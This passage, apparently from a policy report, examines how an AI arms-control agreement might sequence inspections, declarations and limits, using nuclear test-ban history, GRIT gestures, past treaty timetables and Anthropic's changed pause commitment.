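The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman turned Khrushchev's worry into a formal model in 2020. A state that joins an agreement has to let its rival see enough to tell whether it is cheating. The same access may show the rival where to strike, or how weak the state is, and the rival can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns. Sometimes the least inspection that would expose cheating still reveals more than the state can safely show. Both states then keep arming, although they would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this in the interwar arms races, the Cold War, and the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War.

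Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 points to each government. Cheating would gain a government another 12 points if it went unnoticed and lose it 8 if the other side detected it, so the government complies if the chance of detection is at least 60 per cent. Suppose also that the chance of detecting a violation equals the share of a country's data-centre records that inspectors see. If full access would expose secrets worth 10 points, the 60 per cent access needed to deter cheating would expose 6 points' worth, which is more than the agreement is worth. Less access would make cheating attractive, and more would expose even more secrets. But if full access would expose only 7 points' worth of secrets, any level between 60 and about 71 per cent would be acceptable.

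Opening records before the limits apply makes the bargain riskier. In the more favourable case, a government that opens 60 per cent of its records loses 4.2 points, and it gains 5 only if the limits follow. It should therefore refuse to open them first unless it thinks the limits are at least 84 per cent likely to follow. Opening a tenth of the records at each stage would lower the initial risk, though not necessarily by nine-tenths, because the first data centre an inspector visits may reveal a design that the company uses everywhere.

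In 2023, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added an explanation of why some technologies are harder to limit. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to tell them apart. If the technology is also spread through the economy and the armed forces, a close look reveals many unrelated secrets. Technologies with both problems are the hardest to control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) repeats their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

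Daley places the computing behind advanced AI somewhere between the two. Outsiders can find a large cluster of chips, but it may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency in the same week. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The inspector would then also learn how quickly the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work.

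### Does better analysis help?

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks better monitoring technology could make agreement harder to reach, even though the hope is that it will let inspectors learn more from less access. An AI system that can spot a hidden training run in a set of records can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them, especially if it combines them with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and shipments. If a government fears this, it will hand over less data. The other side is then less certain about compliance and asks for more access, which makes the first government more worried about spying.

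Whether it does depends on whether the detection of cheating or the extraction of secrets improves faster. In the case where full access means a loss of 7 points, if better analysis doubles both detection and extraction, inspectors need only 30 per cent of the records, but each gives away twice as much, so the loss is still 4.2. If the secrets extracted from each record triple while detection only doubles, the loss rises to 6.3, and the agreement is no longer worth having. If detection improves more than extraction, there is more room for a deal. Daley gives one good reason to expect extraction to improve faster, because a government has to consider what its rival might learn from stored data with future AI systems. Better detection in ten years' time would do much less to deter a violation today. Some improvements, though, such as better analysis of satellite images, need no access at all.

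Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Inspectors should receive only the answer to the compliance question, separated from everything else by technical means, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A device in a data centre might report only that the site had trained no model above the threshold that month. In the example where full access means a loss of 10 points and no level of inspection is acceptable, a filter that blocked half the leakage would reduce the loss from 6 to 3 and make the agreement worthwhile.

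Nobody has shown that this would work between rival states, and Daley calls it conjecture. He cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, none of which involved a national intelligence service trying to defeat the filter. Even one-word answers reveal more as they accumulate. A device that reports every day whether a site is running anything large gives a rival the dates of every major training run there. Monthly reports reveal less but delay detection. A filter on a declared data centre also does not help find undeclared ones.

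Either country could tamper with the filter if it built the device alone. The host country could rig it to report compliance whatever happens, and the inspecting country could hide a way of sending secrets home. It would be sensible for the two countries to build it together and both try to break it. They could do this in an empty building, without limiting anything or opening a real data centre.

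### Testing the method before agreeing the limit

In the essay *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon urge AI specialists to prepare the technical work for verification now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. Their main precedents come from nuclear testing, where scientists had to tell explosions from earthquakes and measure how large the explosions were.

From 1976, the Group of Scientific Experts, which reported to the disarmament conference in Geneva, designed and tested a worldwide network for detecting underground nuclear explosions. No treaty yet banned all such explosions, and negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not begin until 1994. In the group's first large trial, in 1984, countries mostly exchanged summaries of the signals their stations detected. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged the recordings themselves. In 1995, the group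 began running a prototype of the whole system. The negotiators, who completed the treaty in 1996, built much of this work into its monitoring system.

The group could practise on earthquakes, and recordings of earthquakes reveal very little about anyone's weapons. AI specialists may lack this advantage. Their nearest equivalent would be to practise on training runs that contain nothing secret, which would show whether the equipment works but not whether it protects valuable secrets. Daley also points out that the group took two decades and could rely on existing arms-control institutions. He suggests short cycles of testing for AI, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The test-ban treaty has still not entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

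The other precedent led more directly to a working agreement. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons. Seismologists can estimate the size of a test from the shaking it causes, but the estimate depends on the rock. Shock waves from the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, travelled more efficiently than those from Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada explosions made Soviet tests look larger than they were. The two governments had agreed to exchange geological data that would help correct this, but only when they ratified the treaty. The United States then delayed ratification, in part because it doubted it could verify the limit.

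Both governments said in 1976 that they would respect the limit anyway, so in effect the limit came first and verification later. One problem with this was that the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union during the 1980s of probably exceeding 150 kilotons, and the two sides had no agreed measurement that could settle the matter.

In August 1988, the two countries began the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure an American nuclear test, and the following month American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Washington favoured a method that used a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed indicated the size of the explosion. Moscow preferred seismic measurement, and the experiment let them compare the two methods on the same explosions. In June 1990, they signed a new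 protocol that allowed on-site measurement of the larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after they had signed it.

The experiment was not solely responsible for this success. Relations had already improved enough for the two governments to sign a treaty in 1987 eliminating a whole class of missiles, and without that improvement neither would have let the other's scientists near a nuclear test. The experiment also dealt with the easier part of verification, since each side measured an announced explosion at a known site. In an AI equivalent, American and Chinese engineers would measure the same declared training run with rival methods. That could settle a disagreement about how to count computation, but it would not detect an undeclared run.

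### Three inspections or seven

States that agree on monitoring instruments can still face a political choice. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists agreed in Geneva on a design for a network of about 180 monitoring posts to police a complete nuclear test ban. Within months, new American data suggested that the network would miss more underground tests than the scientists had thought. By early 1963, as Daley recounts, the best-known remaining disagreement was over the number of on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev offered three, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

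No scientist could have shown that either three or seven inspections a year was the correct number. Suppose that instruments pick up 70 unexplained tremors in a year and inspectors choose among them at random. If one is a secret test, three inspections have about a 4 per cent chance of finding it, and seven have a 10 per cent chance. If five are secret tests, the chance of finding at least one is about 20 per cent with three inspections and 42 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would do better than this because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. Someone still had to decide how large a chance was enough, and how many Soviet military sites foreigners should see to achieve it. In Washington, that decision depended partly on what the Senate would accept.

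The negotiators never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. In August 1963, after Kennedy had announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere, they signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. Each side could detect such explosions without entering the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of them over the following decades.

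Better measurement could help to establish how large an explosion had been, as in 1988, but not how much doubt a government should accept. The 1963 treaty avoided that question by leaving underground tests, which needed inspectors, out of the ban. An AI agreement could do something similar by limiting only what satellites can see, such as the number of very large data centres. This would be quick to agree and would avoid most of the spying problem. But it would not cover distillation or military software, and companies might move their work into smaller buildings, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

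### What each side risks

Each order places its main risks on different governments, depending on who is ahead.

| Order | Risk to the side that is ahead | Risk to the side that is behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification first | It reveals how it got ahead | It reveals its weaknesses, and the limits may never follow |
| Both together, in stages | The other side hides what the current stage doesn't cover | The stages stop while the leader still has an advantage |
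| Limits first | It gives up its lead while the other side continues in secret | It can't tell whether the leader has really stopped |

In 1946, the United States, then the leader, wanted verification first because it had less to lose from openness than the Soviet Union did. With AI, it might be more reluctant, because much of its advantage is in a few companies' methods and designs, which close inspection would be most likely to reveal. China would also have reason to hesitate, since an inspector who counted its chips would learn about any it had acquired despite American export controls.

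The choice should also depend on how easily a government could undo the limit. If it only has to pause some training runs, it can restart them as soon as it suspects cheating, so it risks little by starting the limit before inspections are ready. If it has to destroy chips, waiting for working inspections makes much more sense. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was fairly easy to reverse, which helps to explain why both governments could respect it for years while still arguing about how to measure yields.

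### Joint tests, declarations and inspectors

The 1946 proposals ran into difficulty partly because they treated control as a single system that came either before the ban or after it. Verification includes several activities, and governments can start them at different times. They can test equipment together first, because a joint test requires little access and doesn't need a limit to be in place.

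The case for early declarations is stronger than the case for early inspections. Goldschmidt points out that the United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and about two dozen in mid-1948, so it could not have hidden a significant number. Once the superpowers had tens of thousands, a country could easily hide enough to matter, and nobody could be confident that a declaration was complete. Stocks of AI chips are growing too, and a list drawn up early would be easier to check against factory and sales records.

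While nobody can inspect its list, a government could still leave out a secret site, or declare chips it doesn't have and later take credit for scrapping them. But its account would then have to stay consistent with any evidence that emerged later. If the government considers the list too sensitive to share, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the list that doesn't reveal the contents. When it later disclosed the list, the other side could recompute the code and confirm that the list hadn't changed.

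Soon after the McCloy–Zorin exchange, the United States took up an idea from Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, that addressed both sides' complaints by letting inspectors in gradually. Each country would divide its territory into zones, and at each stage the other side would choose some of them to inspect in full, including the weapons the country was keeping. Most of the territory would stay closed at first, as Khrushchev wanted, but a government with hidden weapons could not know which zone would be inspected next. The Soviet Union did not accept the proposal.

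With ten zones and one opened at each stage, a government hiding a data centre would have a 10 per cent chance of exposure in the first stage and a 30 per cent chance by the third. This approach might suit large clusters of chips, which are hard to move once the other side has chosen their zone. It would do little to expose a finished model, which its owner could copy to another zone before the inspectors arrived.

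## Can one side safely move first?

Joint tests, exchanged lists and inspection zones all require two governments to agree first. A government can instead take a small step alone and wait to see whether its rival does something similar. The risk is that the rival does nothing in return or sees the step as a trick.

### Osgood's rules

*An Alternative to War or Surrender*, a 1962 book by the American psychologist Charles Osgood, set out a method for moving first. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. Osgood thought that each superpower saw the other's weapons as proof of hostility and so built more of its own. He hoped that a series of friendly acts could start the same process in reverse.

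According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, the government first announces that the two sides share interests and that it wants to reduce tension. It also announces each step in advance, because the rival might miss an unannounced troop withdrawal or mistake it for a budget cut. It then takes the step on the announced date, even if the rival has promised nothing. If it missed the date, the rival would have reason to ignore the next announcement.

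The government invites a response but doesn't demand one. A leader who gives in to a demand may look weak, and the rival may find a different concession easier to make. Osgood wanted the government to keep taking steps for a while even without a response, since a suspicious rival may need to see several before it believes they are sincere.

The government keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, which in 1962 meant nuclear missiles that could survive an attack. If the rival takes advantage, the government responds at about the same level and then resumes its offers. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger.

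Osgood's own examples were modest. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a news report on his talk to a Harvard student peace group, mentions withdrawing from some foreign bases. He also suggested making the American early warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

### Laboratory tests

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested these rules in the 1970s and 1980s. His volunteers usually played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for points against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had scripted. In a 1978 experiment with Michael Collins, volunteers cooperated more with an opponent that announced its cooperative moves and then made them than with one that always competed or one that cooperated at random half the time. In a review the same year, Lindskold concluded that laboratory research broadly supported Osgood's proposal.

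In another of Lindskold's experiments, the scripted opponent responded to a volunteer's penalty with an equal penalty, a penalty of 5 or 20 points, or none. It then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Volunteers who had received an equal penalty cooperated more at first than those who had received 5 or 20 points. The difference soon faded, presumably because the opponent never punished anyone who exploited its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally, so the experiment only partly supports Osgood's advice.

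These games also left out the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding whether a rival will keep its promises. The experimenters had scripted the opponent to keep them. The volunteers also saw every move immediately, so there was no detection lag.

### When a gesture is evidence

When one state makes a gesture, the other has to ask whether a state that planned to cheat would have done the same. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) builds a theory around this question, in which gestures can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

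Suppose American officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that the Chinese government is trustworthy. They expect a trustworthy government to make a certain gesture 90 per cent of the time and an exploitative one to make it 30 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such governments, 40 would be trustworthy and 36 of those would make the gesture, as would 18 of the 60 exploitative ones. Since 36 of the 54 governments that make the gesture are trustworthy, seeing it should raise the officials' estimate from 40 per cent to about 67 per cent.

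Two-thirds is the break-even level of trust in the earlier example, where a single exchange brought a gain of 5 from an honest partner and a loss of 10 from a cheat. The gesture would therefore move the officials from clear refusal to indifference. How far it moves them depends mostly on how often exploiters make the same gesture.

| Chance that an exploiter makes the gesture | Belief after seeing it | Belief after not seeing it |
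| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 67% | 9% |
| 5% | 92% | 7% |

A second gesture with the same odds would raise the 67 per cent to 86 if it were independent of the first. It probably wouldn't be, because a patient exploiter would make both gestures.

It is also hard to find a gesture that exploiters will avoid, because they have more to gain from being trusted. In the same example, a government that persuades its rival to concede gains 5 if it concedes too and 15 if it doesn't. A gesture that lowers its payoff by 3 is worth making in both cases, so the rival can't tell from the gesture whether the government intends to concede. The gesture would separate the two kinds of government completely only if it lowered an exploiter's payoff by more than 15 and a trustworthy government's by less than 5.

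Some steps come close to this because they remove a government's means of exploiting the other side. A government that pulls its tanks back from a border gives up little if it never meant to invade and a great deal if it did. A government that opened a data centre to inspectors would lose most if it were hiding something there, although even an honest government could lose secrets.

Scholars disagree about how often a state can find a signal of benign intentions that requires enough sacrifice to be believed but is still safe to send. Yoder and Haynes (2020) contrast offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, with theorists who think a benign state can always find such a signal. They add that little empirical work has addressed the question.

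### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and within days Khrushchev said he was halting production of strategic bombers. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June and the partial test ban in August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this sequence the "Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a real-world trial of ideas like Osgood's.

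The effect of Kennedy's 1963 suspension of atmospheric nuclear tests is hard to isolate because other conditions also favored a test ban. He announced in the same speech that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to hold test ban talks in Moscow. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both superpowers eight months earlier. Each had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could continue testing underground, so each gave up little by stopping atmospheric tests.

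The two governments had stopped testing once before, in late 1958, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. Keeping the ability to retaliate, as Osgood advised, therefore means keeping test sites and staff ready as well as keeping existing weapons.

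### Gorbachev's moratorium

In late July 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. Gorbachev extended it several times even though the United States did not join, much as Osgood would have recommended. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

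The Reagan administration said that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, that it could not verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had stopped only after a busy series of tests. The last objection is a good one by Kydd's standard, since a government planning to cheat could easily pause after finishing its tests. But American officials had little desire to stop testing, so a more convincing gesture might have failed too.

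As a useful side effect of the moratorium, the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American seismologists, working with a private environmental group, set up instruments near the test site in Kazakhstan in 1986. Allowing the instruments was better evidence of good faith than extending the moratorium again, because a government planning secret tests would have had more to fear from them. In Kydd's account, Gorbachev won American trust only by making greater sacrifices, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and eastern Europe.

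### The 1991–92 initiatives

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Most of the plan did not depend on a Soviet response. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, only a proposed dialogue and a formal agreement on long-range weapons, which became the START II treaty, required reciprocity. The most senior Soviet leaders and close American allies learned of the plan only hours before the announcement.

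Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service. By comparison, they had needed nine years to negotiate the first START treaty.

*Just GRIT and Bear It* credits Osgood's approach with helping each side see past its image of the other as an enemy under both Kennedy and Bush. A simpler explanation is that both presidents asked for something the other side already wanted or could easily do. In 1991, officials in Washington and Moscow feared losing control of small nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. With Germany reunified and the Warsaw Pact gone, many of the American weapons no longer had a plausible target. By contrast, Washington would have had to give up a weapons programme it valued to join Gorbachev's moratorium. Three cases can't show how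 much Osgood's method contributed, but they give little reason to expect that it would lead a government to accept a limit it opposed.

The 1991 pledges were made quickly, but they were not durable. They included no inspections and no agreed count of the weapons. The United States finished dismantling its nuclear artillery shells in 2003. Russia said it had made large cuts, but American officials said in 2004 that they doubted it had fully kept its promises on ground-launched weapons. Russia's foreign ministry replied that the pledges were goodwill gestures and created no legal obligation. The two sides had no procedure for settling the dispute. The United States retired its nuclear cruise missile for submarines, but Congress ordered work on a new one in 2023, and Bush's pledge did not legally prevent this.

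*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) reassessed the initiatives when formal arms control was breaking down. Informal steps are easiest to take at such times, but they are a poor substitute for a verified treaty if relations keep worsening.

### What a first move on AI could look like

A government could end training runs above a threshold, whatever its rival did. It could offer, as Kennedy did, to hold back only as long as its rival held back. Or it could try a reversible pause, perhaps halting its largest runs for 60 days and letting foreign experts confirm this, before deciding whether to extend the halt.

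Unconditional restraint is the most dangerous of these for a government whose rival might take a decisive lead. A conditional offer limits that danger only if the government can tell whether its rival is holding back. Kennedy had instruments that could detect explosions thousands of kilometres away, but governments have nothing as good for detecting hidden training runs. A reversible trial limits the loss. A country that is six months ahead would lose about a third of its lead in a 60-day halt if its rival kept working at the same pace. But because the country can easily restart, a short halt is weak evidence of what it will do later.

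### Anthropic's pause commitment

AI companies face a similar choice. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the protections its models would need at each level of capability. The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Many people took this as a promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

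However, Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy always had an escape clause. At first, the clause covered only an extreme emergency. The second version widened it to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem in which a developer that paused while others continued would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

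In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company had supported a long laboratory trial of biological risks, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Government action had been slow, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections alone.

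Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old rules had distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause or slowdown, so there was enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He also expected outsiders to see a pause as a false alarm while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous. He doubted that the situation was a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. If he is right about those companies, no unilateral restraint would persuade them to follow.

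Williams and Freund took a different view of the likely effect. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. Anthropic never paused under the old policy, so its experience can't show which view is right. They also worried that the company was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But on balance, they preferred that the company state honestly what it would do rather than make a commitment it would not keep.

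By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) had reported a wider retreat among AI companies. That fits their worry about competitors, but the same commercial pressure could have led each company to retreat without copying Anthropic.

Other critics objected to how Anthropic had presented its promise. One reader, discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, argued that a pledge to delay "if needed" would be an odd way to say that the company would delay only if others did. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, accused the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges." The charge of weakening is accurate, at least for the promise to pause, but "quietly" is hard to reconcile with the February change, which Anthropic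 announced and explained on the day.

### From a promise to a conditional offer

The February policy replaced the pause commitment with conditional ones. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match a highly capable model Anthropic had, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. It would stop waiting if it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model could make the same case, it would match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary.

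These conditions are demanding, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know whether they apply. If five competitors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be only 33 per cent, and Anthropic would still need to find out that they had. Two governments would have fewer parties to watch, but they would have much less access to each other than American companies have through shared suppliers, staff who change jobs and published reports.

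### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced something closer to a reversible trial. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company would continue smaller-scale research and could extend the delay if progress was too slow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass humans. The reply was encouraging, but it required OpenAI to give up much less than a matching delay would have.

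Outsiders can't easily confirm Anthropic's delay either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. It still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing is a costly signal in Kydd's sense, since a lying company would risk more by making it than an honest one would.

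The commentary also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by earlier holding back the Mythos model from February to June. If so, that was a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which could let them confirm future delays. Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by an American company, so a government making a similar commitment would probably have to admit evaluators its rival trusted.

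## How did past treaties schedule declarations, inspections and reductions?

Unlike the nuclear pledges of 1991, formal treaties of the same era gave inspectors rights of access and set dates for almost every step, sometimes to the day.

Four past treaties have timetables detailed enough to compare. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, capped long-range nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons worldwide. All days, months and years in the table are measured from each treaty's entry into force. A delivery vehicle is a missile or bomber.

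| | INF | START I | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry into force | 1 June 1988 | 5 December 1994 | 5 February 2011 | 29 April 1997 |
| First data exchange | With the signed treaty, updated by day 30 | With the signed treaty, updated by day 30 | By day 45 | By day 30 |
| First inspections of declared stocks | Days 30 to 90 | Days 85 to 205, as amended | From day 60 | Promptly after the declaration |
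| Interim limits | Month 29: deployed missiles carrying at most 180 warheads | Month 36: 2,100 delivery vehicles and 9,150 warheads. Month 60: 1,900 and 7,950 | None | Share of the most dangerous weapons destroyed: 1% by year 3, 20% by year 5, 45% by year 7 |
| Final limit | Zero by year 3 | 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads by year 7 | 700 deployed delivery vehicles, 1,550 warheads and 800 launchers and bombers by year 7 | Zero by year 10, or year 15 with an extension |
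| End of inspections | Year 13 (31 May 2001) | Expiry in December 2009 | Expiry in February 2026, though the last took place in March 2020 | No end date |

In INF and START I, the two sides first listed their weapons well before the treaty took effect. The INF text held by the Reagan Library (1987) refers to an inventory of each side's missiles as of 1 November 1987, five weeks before the signing. START I's inventory dated from September 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty. Each government could compare the other's list with its own intelligence before deciding whether to ratify.

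But INF required both sides to stop producing and flight-testing the banned missiles on the treaty's first day, 30 days before inspectors could arrive. The gap was tolerable because a factory could not build many missiles in a month.

### The first count

INF inspectors had 60 days to visit the sites the other side had listed, except missile factories, and count what was there. International Information Programs, a US government information service, gives the period as 90 days, apparently counting from the treaty's first day.

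These baseline inspections gave inspectors a confirmed count to check against on later visits. Suppose the Soviet Union declared 12 missiles at a base and inspectors found 12. If it then reported sending three away for destruction, a team arriving at short notice should find nine. A tenth missile would be evidence of cheating, or at least of poor record-keeping.

Inspectors can count weapons reliably only if the weapons stay in place during the count. START I therefore banned exercises that dispersed mobile missiles from their bases during the period of baseline inspections. For later inspections, the US State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol* gave the host one hour after inspectors named a site to stop anything large enough to hold a missile from leaving, and usually nine hours to get the inspectors there.

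Weapons left off the list were harder to find. In 1990, American officials learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, which the INF Treaty banned. The Soviet government said it had transferred them before signing the treaty, which required each party to list only the missiles it possessed. The omission was arguably legal, but the US government regarded it as bad faith.

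Syria's chemical declaration was a much more serious failure. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and accepted a timetable of months instead of years. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, then spent a decade asking about gaps in the declaration. Its inspectors found traces of nerve agents that the declaration didn't explain, and Syria repeatedly amended it. International investigators held the Syrian government responsible for a 2017 sarin attack that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, but the government denied it. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might need checking, while Syria had declared 27.

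The fast schedule still removed a large stockpile during a civil war, which a slower one might not have done. However, the progress reports measured destruction against Syria's own list, so they could show 100 per cent while weapons remained. The convention does let a member send inspectors to a place that another member never declared. The OPCW conducts these challenge inspections on request, as well as routine visits to declared sites, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century.

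### How interim targets exposed delay

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. It was due to destroy 1 per cent of the most dangerous category by April 2000, the third anniversary of the convention, but it had destroyed none by then and reached 1 per cent only in 2003.

Other members therefore had formal evidence of the problem seven years before the final deadline. The United States and several other countries, which helped pay for Russian destruction plants, would probably have known about Russia's difficulties anyway, since Moscow was open about lacking the money. But because Russia missed the target, it had to request an extension, explain the delay and present a plan. Under the OPCW's text of the verification annex, extending one target did not automatically postpone the next, so a late government was supposed to catch up.

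Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention repeatedly extended the deadlines for destroying stockpiles. The United States met the first two targets on time but destroyed 45 per cent of its stockpile about three years late. The United States and Russia then both missed the latest date the convention allowed, 29 April 2012, by which time the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent. The other members let both countries continue under closer reporting and penalized neither. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The interim targets revealed the delays early but could not speed up the opening of destruction plants.

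The convention's steps also grow over time. Governments had to destroy 1 per cent of the most dangerous weapons in the first phase, then another 19, 25 and 55 per cent. The earlier bargaining examples instead needed small last steps, because a party near the end has little left to lose. The annex gives practical reasons for starting slowly, including gaining experience and preserving each country's security during destruction. The large final step was less dangerous than those examples suggest, because the convention and its inspections have no end date, and neither Washington nor Moscow still placed much military value on these weapons.

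New START had no interim limits. When it took effect, Russia reported 1,537 deployed warheads, just below the final limit of 1,550. Its count rose to 1,796 by September 2016, which was legal because the limit did not apply until February 2018. By then, Russia reported 1,444. An observer in 2016 could not have told from the treaty whether Russia was replacing old missiles with new ones or planning to ignore the deadline. An interim limit might have made this clear earlier, but both countries complied without one. Because neither had to make large cuts, their compliance is weak evidence about whether a treaty that requires large cuts could work without interim limits.

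### Keeping the two sides level

START I set the same ceilings on the same dates for both countries, although the Soviet Union started with more delivery vehicles. To reach the first ceiling of 2,100, the United States had to remove 146 of the 2,246 in its 1990 inventory, and the Soviet Union 400 of its 2,500. Any country above the ceiling on that date would be breaking the treaty. This limited how far behind a complying party could fall before it had a clear reason to stop its own reductions, much as small steps limit what a cheat can gain before detection.

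A limit on total weapons can leave the most dangerous ones in place. American planners worried especially about the SS-18, a huge Soviet missile with ten warheads. START I allowed 154 missiles of this size, half of what the Soviet Union had, but that cap applied only in year seven. The Soviet Union could have met the earlier ceilings by retiring old missiles and keeping every SS-18 until then. According to a summary of START I by PNND, a disarmament network of legislators, a side letter prevented this by requiring the destruction of 22 SS-18 launchers every year for seven years.

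The INF Treaty set equal ceilings for both sides but required very unequal cuts. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the encyclopedia entry *INF Treaty*. The interim ceiling was 180 warheads for each side. That allowed the Soviet Union 60 deployed SS-20s, its main missile, with three warheads each, and the United States 180 single-warhead missiles. Both sides also had to withdraw whole units at a time, such as an entire SS-20 regiment, so neither could take a few missiles from every unit and keep all the units working.

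The phases did not make one side's cuts conditional on the other's. In July 2001, the United States passed the 20 per cent mark in destroying its chemical weapons and kept going, although Russia had destroyed none. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in the 1980s, before the convention existed. A government that valued its weapons more might have stopped, so the chemical record doesn't show that a country would keep giving up something it wanted to keep while its rival fell three years behind.

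### Why inspections outlasted destruction

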